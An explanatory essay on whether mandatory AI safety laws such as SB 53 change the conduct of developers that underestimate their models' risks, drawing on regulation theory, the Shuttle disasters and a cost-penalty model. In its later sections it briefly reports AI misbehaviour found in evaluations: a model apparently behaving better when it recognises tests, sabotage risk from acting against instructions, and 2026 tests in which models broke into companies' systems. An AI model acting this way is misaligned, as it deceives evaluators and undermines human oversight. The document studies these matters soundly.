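# Do mandatory safety rules bind AI developers who underestimate their own systems' risks?

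## What it means for a safety rule to bind a developer

Mandatory AI safety rules legally require companies that build AI systems to take precautions, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, or writing a plan to limit severe risks and then following it. Until recently, companies decided on these precautions for themselves. California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act now require some of them from frontier developers, the companies that train the largest general-purpose models. One argument for requiring them is that a company can be wrong about its own product. An optimistic developer, one that expects less harm from its system than the evidence warrants, sees little reason to pay for precautions, and it is unclear whether a law changes its conduct much.

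A developer could respond to a safety rule in very different ways while holding the same opinion of its model. Suppose a law requires every developer to test a new model, before release, for the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon. A developer that is sure the test will find nothing might skip it and hope that nobody checks. It might have two engineers spend an afternoon putting a few obvious questions to the model and file a report that satisfies the statute. Or it might hire virologists, give them several weeks to try to get dangerous help out of the model, and hold back the release if they succeed.

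Lawyers call any enforceable command binding. The Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), which a committee of the US National Academies wrote to help regulators choose between types of rule, uses the word in that sense. But it also describes the regulator's aim as an outcome "that would not occur otherwise", which suggests a more useful definition for developers that underestimate their systems' risks: a rule binds when it makes a developer do something it would not have done without the rule. By this definition, a rule that requires a test does not bind a developer that skips it, even though the command is legally binding. If the developer spends an afternoon on the test, the rule has made it do only some extra paperwork.

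Only the changes a safety rule causes count as its benefits, so a developer that already ran the full test voluntarily is a harder case. The law changes nothing the developer does this year, but it may matter a good deal later, when a rival is about to release first and the test would take three weeks. The Transportation Research Board met the same difficulty in offshore oil. In 2010 American regulators required drilling operators to set up safety management systems, but a multinational based in Britain had worked under a similar requirement for years, so it was difficult to tell whether the American rule had changed anything.

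The afternoon's test is nominal compliance: the developer meets the letter of the rule without changing its practice as legislators wanted. Substantive compliance means carrying out the required practice in a way that lowers the risk. Hawn and Ioannou, two business-school researchers, make a similar distinction between organisations that respond to normative pressure symbolically, substantively or not at all. In their model, the response depends on how salient decision-makers find the issue and what they expect to gain and lose by acting. An optimistic developer will presumably find the issue minor, which suggests a symbolic response or inaction.

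Nominal compliance is common enough that people in the offshore industry have a term for it, "pencil-whipping", which means documenting a safety system at length when the documents have little to do with what happens on the rig. Under much of American law, from environmental to health care law, an organisation faces less liability, or none, if it can show an "effective" internal compliance structure. *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* finds little evidence that these structures reduce prohibited conduct, and concludes that they may be largely window-dressing. The article is about misconduct inside firms rather than technical accidents, so its finding applies only loosely to AI testing.

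Complying with the letter of a safety rule sometimes increases the danger. The Transportation Research Board cites a study of hazardous-chemical rules which found that some small firms moved stock off site to stay below the regulated quantity, and as a result kept some of the chemicals in unsafe conditions. Developers could similarly try to stay below the threshold of a law that applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power.

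Requiring a properly run test is not enough to bind an optimistic developer. Such a developer has little reason to object to the test, because it expects a clean result and a release on schedule. But if the result is bad, a developer that was sure of its model can easily explain it away, for example by saying that a question was badly framed or the set-up was unrealistic. A law that lets the developer interpret the result therefore requires it only to run the test.

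### Kinds of safety rule

Some types of rule depend more than others on the firm's own view of its risk. The Transportation Research Board sorts rules by whether they require an action or a result, and by whether they address one contributor to accidents or the whole problem.

| | Commands an action | Commands a result |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses one contributor | Prescriptive rule: give workshop staff protective eyewear | Performance-based rule: sell medicines in packaging that children cannot open |
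| Addresses the whole problem | Management-based rule: a food producer must identify where contamination could enter, then write and follow a plan against it | General duty or liability: keep the workplace free of recognised hazards, or pay for the harm |

A prescriptive rule applies almost regardless of what the firm believes about the risk. A workshop owner who doubts that eye injuries happen must still provide goggles. But the rule relies on the regulator's estimate of the risks, so a firm that only complies will miss whatever the regulator missed. American offshore drilling rules before 2010 consisted largely of narrow technical commands, and many observers presumed that they were working well. President Obama said that new technology had made offshore drilling significantly safer. Weeks later, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers. Critics then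 argued that the rules had encouraged operators to work through a checklist and had done too little to address risks from the way people and equipment interact.

Under a performance-based rule, the regulator sets the required result and the firm chooses how to achieve it. The firm's view of its own risk matters little so long as the test measures the right thing. That condition is hard to meet, because firms can satisfy a test without fixing the underlying problem, and regulators are tempted to measure what is easy to measure. Firms may also have less choice of method than the rule suggests. When the US Environmental Protection Agency cut one engine-emission limit by nearly 90 per cent in 2007, most manufacturers had only one available way to comply, the catalytic converter. Catastrophes pose a more basic problem, because they happen so rarely that a regulator cannot sensibly ask a firm to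 show that it has reduced their number.

Management-based rules leave a firm to estimate its own risks. The firm lists its hazards, ranks them, writes a plan, and checks its own conduct against the plan. These rules require a management system but seldom a particular safety result, so the Transportation Research Board rejects the label "performance-based" that officials and companies often give them. The AI version of this plan is the safety framework, a published document describing how a developer will assess and limit severe risks from its models. A danger the developer does not believe in is likely to get a short entry or none.

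There are still good reasons to use management-based rules. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, concluded from cases in food, industrial and environmental safety that such rules can work where firms differ widely and outsiders find it hard to monitor results. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, apply that reasoning to AI. A fixed rule requires the regulator to know the right action beforehand, and with AI it often will not. For example, a model barred from using race as a variable can still learn to discriminate from postcodes. Coglianese and Crum would keep prescriptive rules for well-understood problems, such as requiring a chatbot to offer a crisis line when someone asks how to harm themselves, and rely on management duties for the rest. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) classes nearly all Western AI regulation up to that point, compulsory or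 voluntary, as management-based.

The approach depends on the firm knowing its own operations better than any regulator could. An optimistic developer meets this condition only in part, because it has the facts but misreads them. Coglianese and Crum discuss a 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving car killed a woman crossing a dark road. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but could not determine what she was. They suggest that a regulator or outside auditor reviewing the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. This is speculation about one accident, but it shows how optimism can leave gaps in a firm's testing under a management-based system. They also accept that firms may "go through the motions" without oversight, so they want some form of auditing.

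Rules of this sort can bind for a time. The Transportation Research Board knew of only one study able to support a causal claim, Lori Bennear's 2007 comparison of more than 30,000 American manufacturing plants. Plants in states that required pollution-prevention planning cut their toxic emissions by about 30 per cent relative to plants elsewhere. After six years the improvement was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because the plants had dealt with the easy problems or because the planning had turned into paperwork. The result is only partly encouraging for AI, because a plant manager who is wrong about emissions can find out by measuring them, while a developer has no comparable way to measure the chance of a catastrophe.

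Disclosure rules have no separate cell in the table. The Transportation Research Board classifies them by purpose. Some inform customers, as calorie labels do, and others make a firm confront its own contribution to a problem, as when a factory has to publish its toxic releases. In both cases the firm decides what precautions to take. The factory reports a quantity, but a developer that must publish its assessment of catastrophic risk reports a judgement, so a developer that underestimates the risk will publish an underestimate.

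Liability, the duty to pay for harm after it has happened, leaves a firm to choose its precautions based on its own estimate of the risk. It can produce the same behaviour as a prescriptive rule. For example, a cleaner may put a warning sign on a wet floor even though no regulation requires one, but only if someone has first thought that a visitor might slip.

### Optimism, disregard and misreporting

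According to the Transportation Research Board, firms may give too little weight to liability because they believe that accidents will not occur, because bankruptcy and insurance limit what they would really pay, or because misconduct earns more than the penalty costs. Only the first reason is optimism. A firm that counts on bankruptcy or on a profitable breach may understand the danger accurately and knowingly disregard it. Strategic misreporting is a third case, in which the firm knows something unwelcome and tells the regulator otherwise. The committee notes that people manipulate or invent data in many areas of policy where those being assessed also collect the figures.

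Three hypothetical developers file the same one-page statement saying that their tests found no dangerous ability. At the first company, the staff believe it. At the second, the managers privately think a disaster is quite possible and expect most of the loss to fall on other people, so they ordered a cursory test. At the third, an engineer found the ability, and the managers removed the finding. A regulator who has only the statement cannot tell the companies apart.

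The remedy depends on why a developer understates a risk. A company that honestly believes its low estimate may respond to better evidence, an outside estimate of the risk, or a rule specific enough that its belief does not matter. Heavier liability will have limited effect on such a company, because it discounts any damages by a probability it believes is close to zero. Managers who already accept that the danger exists but expect others to bear the loss need to face larger or more certain liability. Concealment calls for checks against evidence that the developer does not control, and for penalties on false statements.

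Applying the wrong remedy can do harm. The Transportation Research Board warns that firms may write less ambitious internal plans if regulators threaten harsh punishment for falling short of them. A policy designed to catch cheats could therefore lead an honest but optimistic developer to promise less.

Optimism also undermines voluntary remedies. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes frontier AI as an immature industry whose overconfident founders rely on intuition and lack the experience that makes insurers wary of uncertain, catastrophic risks. It argues that insurers could correct the resulting lack of care, but that insurance would probably have to be mandatory because overconfident people buy too little of it. Voluntary testing and outside review have the same problem, since the developers who most need them are the least likely to ask for them.

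Real companies will not always fit one of these types. A developer can sincerely believe its system is low-risk in large part because that belief suits its release schedule, and its engineers may disagree with the executives who sign the form.

### Evidence from other industries

AI safety laws are too new to have produced much measured evidence, so most of what researchers know about compulsory precautions comes from roads, operating theatres, banks, aviation, factories and other workplaces. In those settings, researchers can sometimes compare people who are subject to a rule with similar people who are not. A driver or plant manager who thinks an accident is unlikely faces a choice that resembles the developer's, so it seems reasonable to learn from what they do, although the resemblance has limits.

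A guard on a saw does the same job from year to year, but a test that was demanding for last year's AI model may be trivial for this year's, so a prescriptive rule can soon become outdated. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of frontier AI, and that developers' emerging safety practices often fit badly with established risk management and may undermine it. Where experts disagree about what makes a test adequate, a regulator will also struggle to show that a particular developer complied in name only.

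Severe accidents are also rare, so researchers and optimistic developers get little evidence that could correct them. Norway's offshore safety regulator compiles an index of major-accident risk from the safety data it collects, and by that measure the risk appeared to fall by about half over a decade. Major accidents were too infrequent to confirm the figure, and the Transportation Research Board could not say how much of any fall the rules had caused. Several years without a severe accident may mean that a rule is working or that nothing has gone wrong yet, but an optimistic developer will naturally read them as proof that it was right.

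Finally, the rules cover only a handful of frontier developers, so nobody can repeat Bennear's comparison of 30,000 plants on them, and one company's conduct could dominate any average. But the small number also makes supervision easier. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that it makes frontier development relatively legible to the law without a huge expansion of the state.

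Offshore regulation in the North Sea gives some idea of what that could look like. British and Norwegian regulators oversee fewer than 500 facilities with relatively large staffs, and they gradually replaced checklist inspectors with engineers and other specialists who scrutinise an operator's safety plan before work begins. Their American counterpart had about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 facilities, and the Transportation Research Board judged the North Sea method impractical there, partly because of those numbers. The objection about numbers is much weaker for frontier AI. Finding the specialists may be harder. The American pipeline regulator has had trouble hiring and keeping expert enforcement staff, partly because private companies pay more.

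## Whether AI developers underestimate their own systems' risks

A developer's optimism factor, or b, is its estimate of a risk divided by the true risk. A developer that puts a 4 per cent risk at 1 per cent has a b of 0.25, and one that puts it at 8 per cent has a b of 2. Nobody knows the true chance that a frontier model will cause a catastrophe, so nobody can show directly that its developer has underestimated it. Most of the evidence is indirect, including an argument about which developer is likely to release first and some experience from organisations that misjudged other dangerous machines.

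### Why the first to release may be an optimist

Suppose three developers have each built a similar model, and the true chance that releasing such a model causes serious harm is 2 per cent. Their safety teams independently estimate the risk at 1, 2 and 3 per cent. All three companies are conscientious, and each will release its model only if it thinks the risk is below 1.5 per cent. The first company releases its model and the other two wait. The three estimates are correct on average, but the only company that releases its model is the one that estimated the risk at half its true level (b = 0.5).

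*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models the general problem with N agents, each of whom estimates the value of an initiative with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the initiative is harmful, and each agent has a probability p of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, p is about 16 per cent. The chance that at least one agent goes ahead is then about half with four agents and above 80 per cent with ten.

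In this model, everyone is unselfish and makes unbiased estimates. Problems arise because the outcome depends on the most favourable estimate. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who had a dozen or two rabbits sent from Europe to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not, whereas Austin reportedly said that a few could do little harm.

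Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse. If bidders estimate an item's value independently, the highest bidder has probably overestimated it. Sensible bidders therefore offer less than their own estimate, because winning would be evidence that they had overestimated. A developer could make the same correction by asking how dangerous its model would seem if every rival had examined a similar one and decided not to release it. In one version of their mathematical model, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that an agent with three others in the same position should act only when its estimate of the value of acting is at least one standard deviation above zero, while a lone agent could act on any positive estimate. If a developer had already made this correction, going first would not by itself show that it was too optimistic.

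Cristian Trout applies both ideas to AI companies in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. He imagines an idealistic founder who believes the company has solved how to align its AI with human values, brushes off the few outsiders who can see what it is doing, and releases the system. The more such founders there are, the more likely a catastrophic mistake becomes. He also suspects the company willing to build the most powerful systems fastest is the one that most underestimates the danger.

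The example depends on assumptions that may not hold for real developers. Its three companies judged the same risk, but if one of them had built a safer model, its lower estimate might have been correct. Their errors were independent, whereas developers that rely on the same tests could all be wrong by the same amount, and then the first to release would be no more mistaken than the rest. The order of release also depends on computing power, money and engineers, as well as on opinions about risk. The company with the 3 per cent estimate could go first if it had a looser standard and twice as many chips.

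There is also a historical objection. *The Unilateralist's Curse* proposes that people in this position should hold back more often, but it concedes that the historical record does not support that advice, as the online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out. Many people who acted alone did a great deal of good. This does not change the arithmetic, but it is a reason not to assume that whoever goes first is wrong.

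### Founders

Selection can put an optimistic developer in the lead even if developers as a group are unbiased, and the group itself may be biased. Trout describes founders as overconfident, citing two reviews of research on entrepreneurs, and attributes their overconfidence partly to venture capital. Investors who make most of their money from a few enormous successes reward founders for taking long shots.

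This evidence is fairly weak for frontier AI. It concerns founders in general, and Trout gives no figures for the people who run AI companies. He also works for a company that insures AI, although it did not fund the article. Some frontier developers belong to large, established firms such as Alphabet, and others were founded by people who said they were worried about AI, which could raise their estimates of the risks. Trout's point about experience is harder to dismiss. Older firms in industries that have experienced catastrophes tend to manage such risks better, and no AI company has experienced one.

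### Estimates of the Space Shuttle's safety

NASA's engineers and managers disagreed widely about how safe their own Space Shuttle was. After the Shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's estimate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

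Feynman collected separate estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a mission to fail.

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure per mission |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Rocketdyne's engineers presumably knew the engines as well as anyone, but their estimate of the risk was over thirty times lower than Marshall's, which complicates the usual lesson that managers should listen to engineers. The outsider gave the highest estimate. Feynman's own rough calculation, based on 16 serious failures in about 250,000 seconds of running, suggested that undiscovered faults alone made the risk at least 1 in 500.

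The managers had access to evidence that could have corrected them. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25, and Feynman thought 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature designs. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and that the Shuttle's chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0" because it did. Feynman did not settle whether management exaggerated for its own benefit or for the public's, so the episode may include misreporting as well as sincere optimism.

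The engineers were probably too optimistic as well. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin 2011) used 30 years of flight experience to estimate the risk of the early missions. The risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with its main causes, and it fell substantially only after major events such as the Challenger accident and the loss of Columbia in 2003. Figures from the study discussed on collectSPACE, a forum for space enthusiasts, put the risk at about 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. On those figures, b was about 0.1 for the engineers and 0.0001 for management.

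The later estimate of the early shuttle flights' risk is also uncertain. If it is right, the 24 flights before Challenger's last had only about a 7 per cent chance of all returning safely. Either NASA was very lucky or the estimate is somewhat too high.

Developers can underestimate risks without being overconfident. Cross and Vesely note in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that new rockets have failed on their early flights significantly more often than formal risk assessments predicted. The assessments typically model a mature rocket, after testing and experience have removed many of the early faults. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by assessing a new model's safeguards as they are meant to work, before anyone has found ways around them.

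### Near misses

Challenger was lost because hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint, but on earlier flights the gas had eroded them, in one case through a third of the ring's radius. An experiment had shown that a ring failed only after a cut one full radius deep, so officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that engineers had designed the rings not to erode at all. If a crack goes a third of the way through a bridge's beam, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

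Feynman found that the same reasoning had weakened other standards. American aviation regulators counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. When cracks appeared in the Shuttle's engines, NASA began to count only a completely broken blade as a failure, so no engine had failed under its definition.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested how people judge near misses. They asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, but gave a quite different rating after a failure. In a second set of studies, people who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not.

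The participants apparently felt safer, though they would not necessarily have calculated a lower probability. This is awkward for safety rules because a developer that has had several near misses could keep writing the same risk estimate in its documents while its staff took less care.

How people describe a near miss also seems to matter. Schneier, in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, who found that people underestimate the next danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. An organisation must also notice the near miss. The business professor Peter Madsen studied two decades of unmanned NASA flights and found that staff were less likely to report near misses when the agency put less emphasis on safety, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014).

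These findings are about students and a space agency. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on AI developers' staff, although the developers now have narrow escapes of their own to interpret, including the 2026 tests in which models broke into real companies' systems.

### Alarm about AI in general

AI company leaders sound less optimistic about the risks of their technology than NASA's managers did. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of things going very badly at 25 per cent.

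But those statements are about AI as a whole. The month after Amodei gave that figure, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) reported a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's deployed models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting against their instructions or purpose. Both could be true, because Amodei's figure covers many companies and future systems, while the report covers one company's models in the summer of 2025.

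AI leaders' warnings about the technology are also what one would expect from optimists in the sense that Trout takes from research on insurance, meaning people who judge the average risk correctly but believe their own is lower. Most drivers, for example, can quote accident statistics without thinking that the figures apply to them. A leader's alarm about AI in general is therefore little evidence of whether the company has judged its own model correctly.

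In principle, one could check whether developers' estimates of the total risk of an AI catastrophe are consistent with their estimates of their own contributions. Suppose that only five companies could cause a catastrophe, and that each puts the total risk at 20 per cent and its own contribution at 1 per cent. The five contributions add up to at most 5 per cent, so either the companies have overestimated the total or at least some of them have underestimated their own contributions. Developers have not published the figures needed for this check, and their estimates of the total may include risk from companies that do not exist yet.

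A developer's low estimate of its system's risks may be right. Its staff have seen the unreleased test results, know which safeguards are running, and can observe the model in daily use. An outsider without that information may reasonably assume the risks are higher. Under the selection argument, a low estimate is a warning sign, but if the developer with the lowest estimate also has the best information, its rivals should move towards its view. The Shuttle shows that close knowledge does not guarantee an accurate estimate. One way to check is to see whether an outsider with the same evidence reaches the same conclusion, as has occasionally happened in AI.

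### The biology trial

Developers may sometimes overestimate their systems' risks. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. OpenAI took the same precaution with GPT-5 in August, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could give a novice that kind of help.

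In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested models from that period in a laboratory with 153 people, most of them undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they had to choose the materials they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

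The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2 per cent), against five in the internet group (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8 per cent succeeded, against 55.3 per cent) and got further through nearly all the intermediate steps. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

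In a companion survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. They also predicted 12 per cent for the internet group, nearly double the actual figure. They had overestimated both how much AI would help and how easily a beginner could do the work.

None of this shows that the precautionary ratings were wrong. Anthropic had said it could not rule out significant help, and the trial could not rule it out either, because the plausible range for the effect extends to more than a doubling. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds on its main measure. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it tested beginners working alone, though people with more training might have got more out of the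 same models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. Models have also improved a great deal since the summer of 2025.

The trial counts against a confident claim that mid-2025 models could enable beginners to do a virologist's work. If Anthropic and OpenAI had made that claim, their b for this risk would probably have been above 1. Instead, they paid for safeguards while unsure whether the models could do this, which is roughly what a legislator would want from them. A law requiring the same safeguards would have changed nothing at either company that summer.

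The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest developers, helped fund the trial. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. The researchers registered their main measure before the work began.

### Outside reviews of developers' assessments

The most direct evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. METR (2025) agreed with the company's pilot report that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 could in theory reason towards bad ends in an "instinctual" way that the tests would not reveal, though METR thought this unlikely.

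In March, METR (2026) reached a similar verdict on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, but with more reservations. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misbehaviour was very low but not negligible. However, it knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more. It also worried that the model had behaved better in tests because it recognised them as tests.

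A third review, in May, was harsher. Anthropic had argued in its report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field, relying partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) found the survey's sample too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative, and had overlooked that a model could greatly speed up AI research before it could fully automate it. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. Anthropic then planned some revisions, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) still found the support for the conclusion inadequate.

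METR accepted Anthropic's rating all three times, which is evidence against gross underestimation. But METR doesn't know the true risk either, and the faults it found mostly made the assessments look more reassuring than they should have. These faults mattered little for Opus 4.6, because the model seems to have been too limited to cause the catastrophe in question. Reasoning with the same gaps could produce the same "very low" rating for a later model capable of causing it.

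METR's agreement also rests partly on the kind of argument Feynman criticised, that past success shows a system is safe. In the March review, METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A few weeks without one are reasonable evidence against a failure that would happen often, but much weaker evidence against one that might happen once in several years of use. Similarly, 24 successful shuttle launches could not distinguish a risk of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 100,000.

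All three reviews concern a single company that agreed to let METR see unpublished material. A developer that invites this scrutiny is probably less optimistic than one that sees no need for it, so the results may make the industry's risk estimates look better than they are. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered several companies, none of which had a right to approve the text, although METR said that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. Even at Anthropic, outside review does not happen every time. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee it, could have requested an external review of the August 2026 risk report, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it had not.

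## How optimism changes the decision to comply

A developer deciding whether to adopt an expensive safety practice can compare the cost with what it expects to lose by going without. Optimism lowers the part of that expected loss that depends on an accident, but it need not affect the rest, such as penalties for noncompliance. A mandate can therefore sometimes lead a developer to adopt the practice when the prospect of paying for an accident would not.

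### The compliance condition

Suppose a law requires a safety practice, and a developer considers only the money. It will adopt the practice if

c ≤ (b × Δp × L) + (q × F)

Here c is the cost of the practice, Δp is how much it actually lowers the chance of an accident, and L is the developer's liability for an accident. The true saving in expected liability is Δp × L. The developer acts on its own estimate of that saving, which is the true saving scaled up or down by the optimism factor b. In the second bracket, q is the chance that the authorities detect and punish a breach and F is the penalty, so q × F is the expected penalty.

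When b is 1 and there is no penalty, this is a common economic test for a precaution. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) applies it to firms that choose whether to take a precaution, such as a drug company deciding whether to warn doctors about a side effect. In the paper's model, a risky firm should take the precaution if the reduction in accident probability, multiplied by the harm, exceeds the cost.

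A developer owes the fine for skipping a required test whether or not its model is dangerous, so even a developer certain that its model is harmless (b = 0) has a reason to run the test if the authorities are likely enough to notice a skipped one. Optimism does lower a developer's estimate of the other losses it would expect from an accident, such as departing customers, just as it lowers its estimate of expected liability.

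A developer's decision to comply depends on how much it thinks the required practice would reduce the risk. It could judge the overall danger correctly and still misjudge that reduction, for example by assuming that its existing safeguards would stop anything a new test might find.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a safety practice costs $40 million and cuts the chance of a serious accident from 3 to 2 per cent. An accident would cost the developer $10 billion in damages, so the practice saves it $100 million in expected liability and is well worth buying. But a developer with a b of 0.2 estimates the saving at only $20 million, so liability alone will not persuade it to spend $40 million.

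| Optimism factor (b) | Saving the developer expects | Expected penalty needed for it to comply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $40 million |
| 0.2 | $20 million | $20 million |
| 0.4 | $40 million | None |
| 1 | $100 million | None |
| 2 | $200 million | None |

A developer with a b of 0.4 underestimates the saving by more than half but still adopts the practice without a rule, because the practice costs so much less than it saves. If the practice cost $90 million instead, a developer with any b below 0.9 would not adopt it voluntarily. Mild optimism therefore matters mainly for precautions that are only just worth their cost.

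The rule does not bind the developer with a b of 2, because that developer would have done what the rule requires anyway. It would pay up to $200 million for a practice that saves $100 million, so its errors make it too cautious, and a law that sets a minimum does not correct them.

The developer with a b of 0.2 will comply only if the expected penalty is at least $20 million. California's SB 53 allows a fine of at most $1 million for a single violation, which is too small even if the authorities catch every breach. A $1.5 billion fine would be large enough even if the chance of punishment were only about 1.3 per cent.

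Legislators could try to get the same result by raising liability. Without a penalty, damages would have to reach $20 billion to make this developer comply. If its b were 0.01, they would have to reach $400 billion, which few companies could pay.

Limited assets can produce the same conduct as optimism. Suppose another developer estimates the risk perfectly but could pay only $2 billion before going bankrupt. Like the optimistic developer, it expects to save only $20 million, so it refuses to spend $40 million. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which companies that deploy AI agents cut their spending on verification towards the minimum feasible level as the liability they actually face approaches zero. An optimism factor close to zero would have much the same effect on a company that faced full liability.

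### When developers misjudge detection

So far we have assumed that the developer knows the true chance of punishment. If that chance is 2 per cent, a $1.5 billion fine carries an expected penalty of $30 million, which is enough to make the developer comply. But if the developer believes the chance is 1 per cent, it expects to pay $15 million and skips the practice.

A developer that is optimistic about its model might still have an accurate view of inspectors. But if the authorities look into a developer's testing only after an accident, a developer that underestimates the chance of an accident also underestimates its chance of being fined. In the example, a developer without the practice has a 3 per cent chance of an accident, so a $1.5 billion fine that is certain to follow one has a true expected cost of $45 million. The developer with a b of 0.2 thinks the chance of an accident is 0.6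 per cent and expects to pay $9 million. It discounts the fine just as it discounts liability for the accident. To avoid this, the authorities have to find breaches at developers that haven't had an accident.

### Paying for the appearance of compliance

Suppose the developer can also buy a nominal version of the practice for $2 million. It produces a report that passes inspection, but it doesn't reduce the risk. The developer with a b of 0.2 now has three options.

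| Choice | Cost | Liability it expects to save | Net cost before penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Nominal version | $2 million | $0 | $2 million |
| Full practice | $40 million | $20 million | $20 million |

Once the authorities punish developers that do nothing, the developer has a reason to choose the nominal version. It estimates that this version costs $18 million less than the full practice, so it will choose it unless the expected penalty for doing so is at least $18 million. With a $1.5 billion fine, the authorities would need a 1.2 per cent chance of recognising the report as inadequate and punishing the developer.

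A higher fine cannot make up for an inspector who checks only that a report exists. A developer that files a poor report then has no chance of being punished for it, so its expected fine is zero, however large the fine. Increasing the fine from $1.5 billion to $15 billion would strengthen the developer's reason to file a report, but not its reason to run a proper test. A $1 million fine would be too small to make the developer file even the paperwork, because it would rather pay the fine than spend $2 million on paperwork.

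Under the same weak inspection, a developer with accurate beliefs would do the work properly rather than adopt the nominal version, because it expects the full practice to save $100 million and leave it $60 million better off. In this example, inspectors can safely skip checking quality only at developers that would do the work properly anyway.

### Liability and minimum standards

Real precautions often come in degrees. A developer can test for a day or for two months, and optimism may shorten the test without eliminating it. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) analyses this kind of choice. In the model, each party spends an amount x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that would do harm h. Society does best when x + p(x)h is as low as possible, which happens when another dollar of care prevents exactly a dollar of expected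 harm.

Liability leads a party to take enough care only if it expects to pay for all the harm it causes. In Shavell's model, a party may escape a lawsuit or have too few assets to pay in full. It therefore considers only the damages it could afford, multiplied by the chance of being sued, and takes too little care. A regulator can set a minimum standard that doesn't depend on lawsuits or assets, but it can't tell how dangerous each party is, so it has to set one standard for everybody. That standard is too strict for the safer parties and too lenient for the more dangerous ones. Shavell concludes that it is often best to use both regulation and liability. The minimum standard should then be lower than under regulation alone, with liability leading the more dangerous parties to exceed it.

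He then supposes that the regulator knows more about the harm than the parties do. In a numerical example, part of the harm is equally likely to be $0, $10,000 or $20,000. Only the regulator knows which, so the parties in effect plan for the average. They have assets of $80,000 and a 90 per cent chance of being sued. If the true figure is $10,000, the best minimum standard alongside liability is $70 of care. If it is $20,000, the best minimum rises to $81, because the parties are now underestimating the harm. If it is $0, the best minimum is $0, because they are already taking more than enough care.

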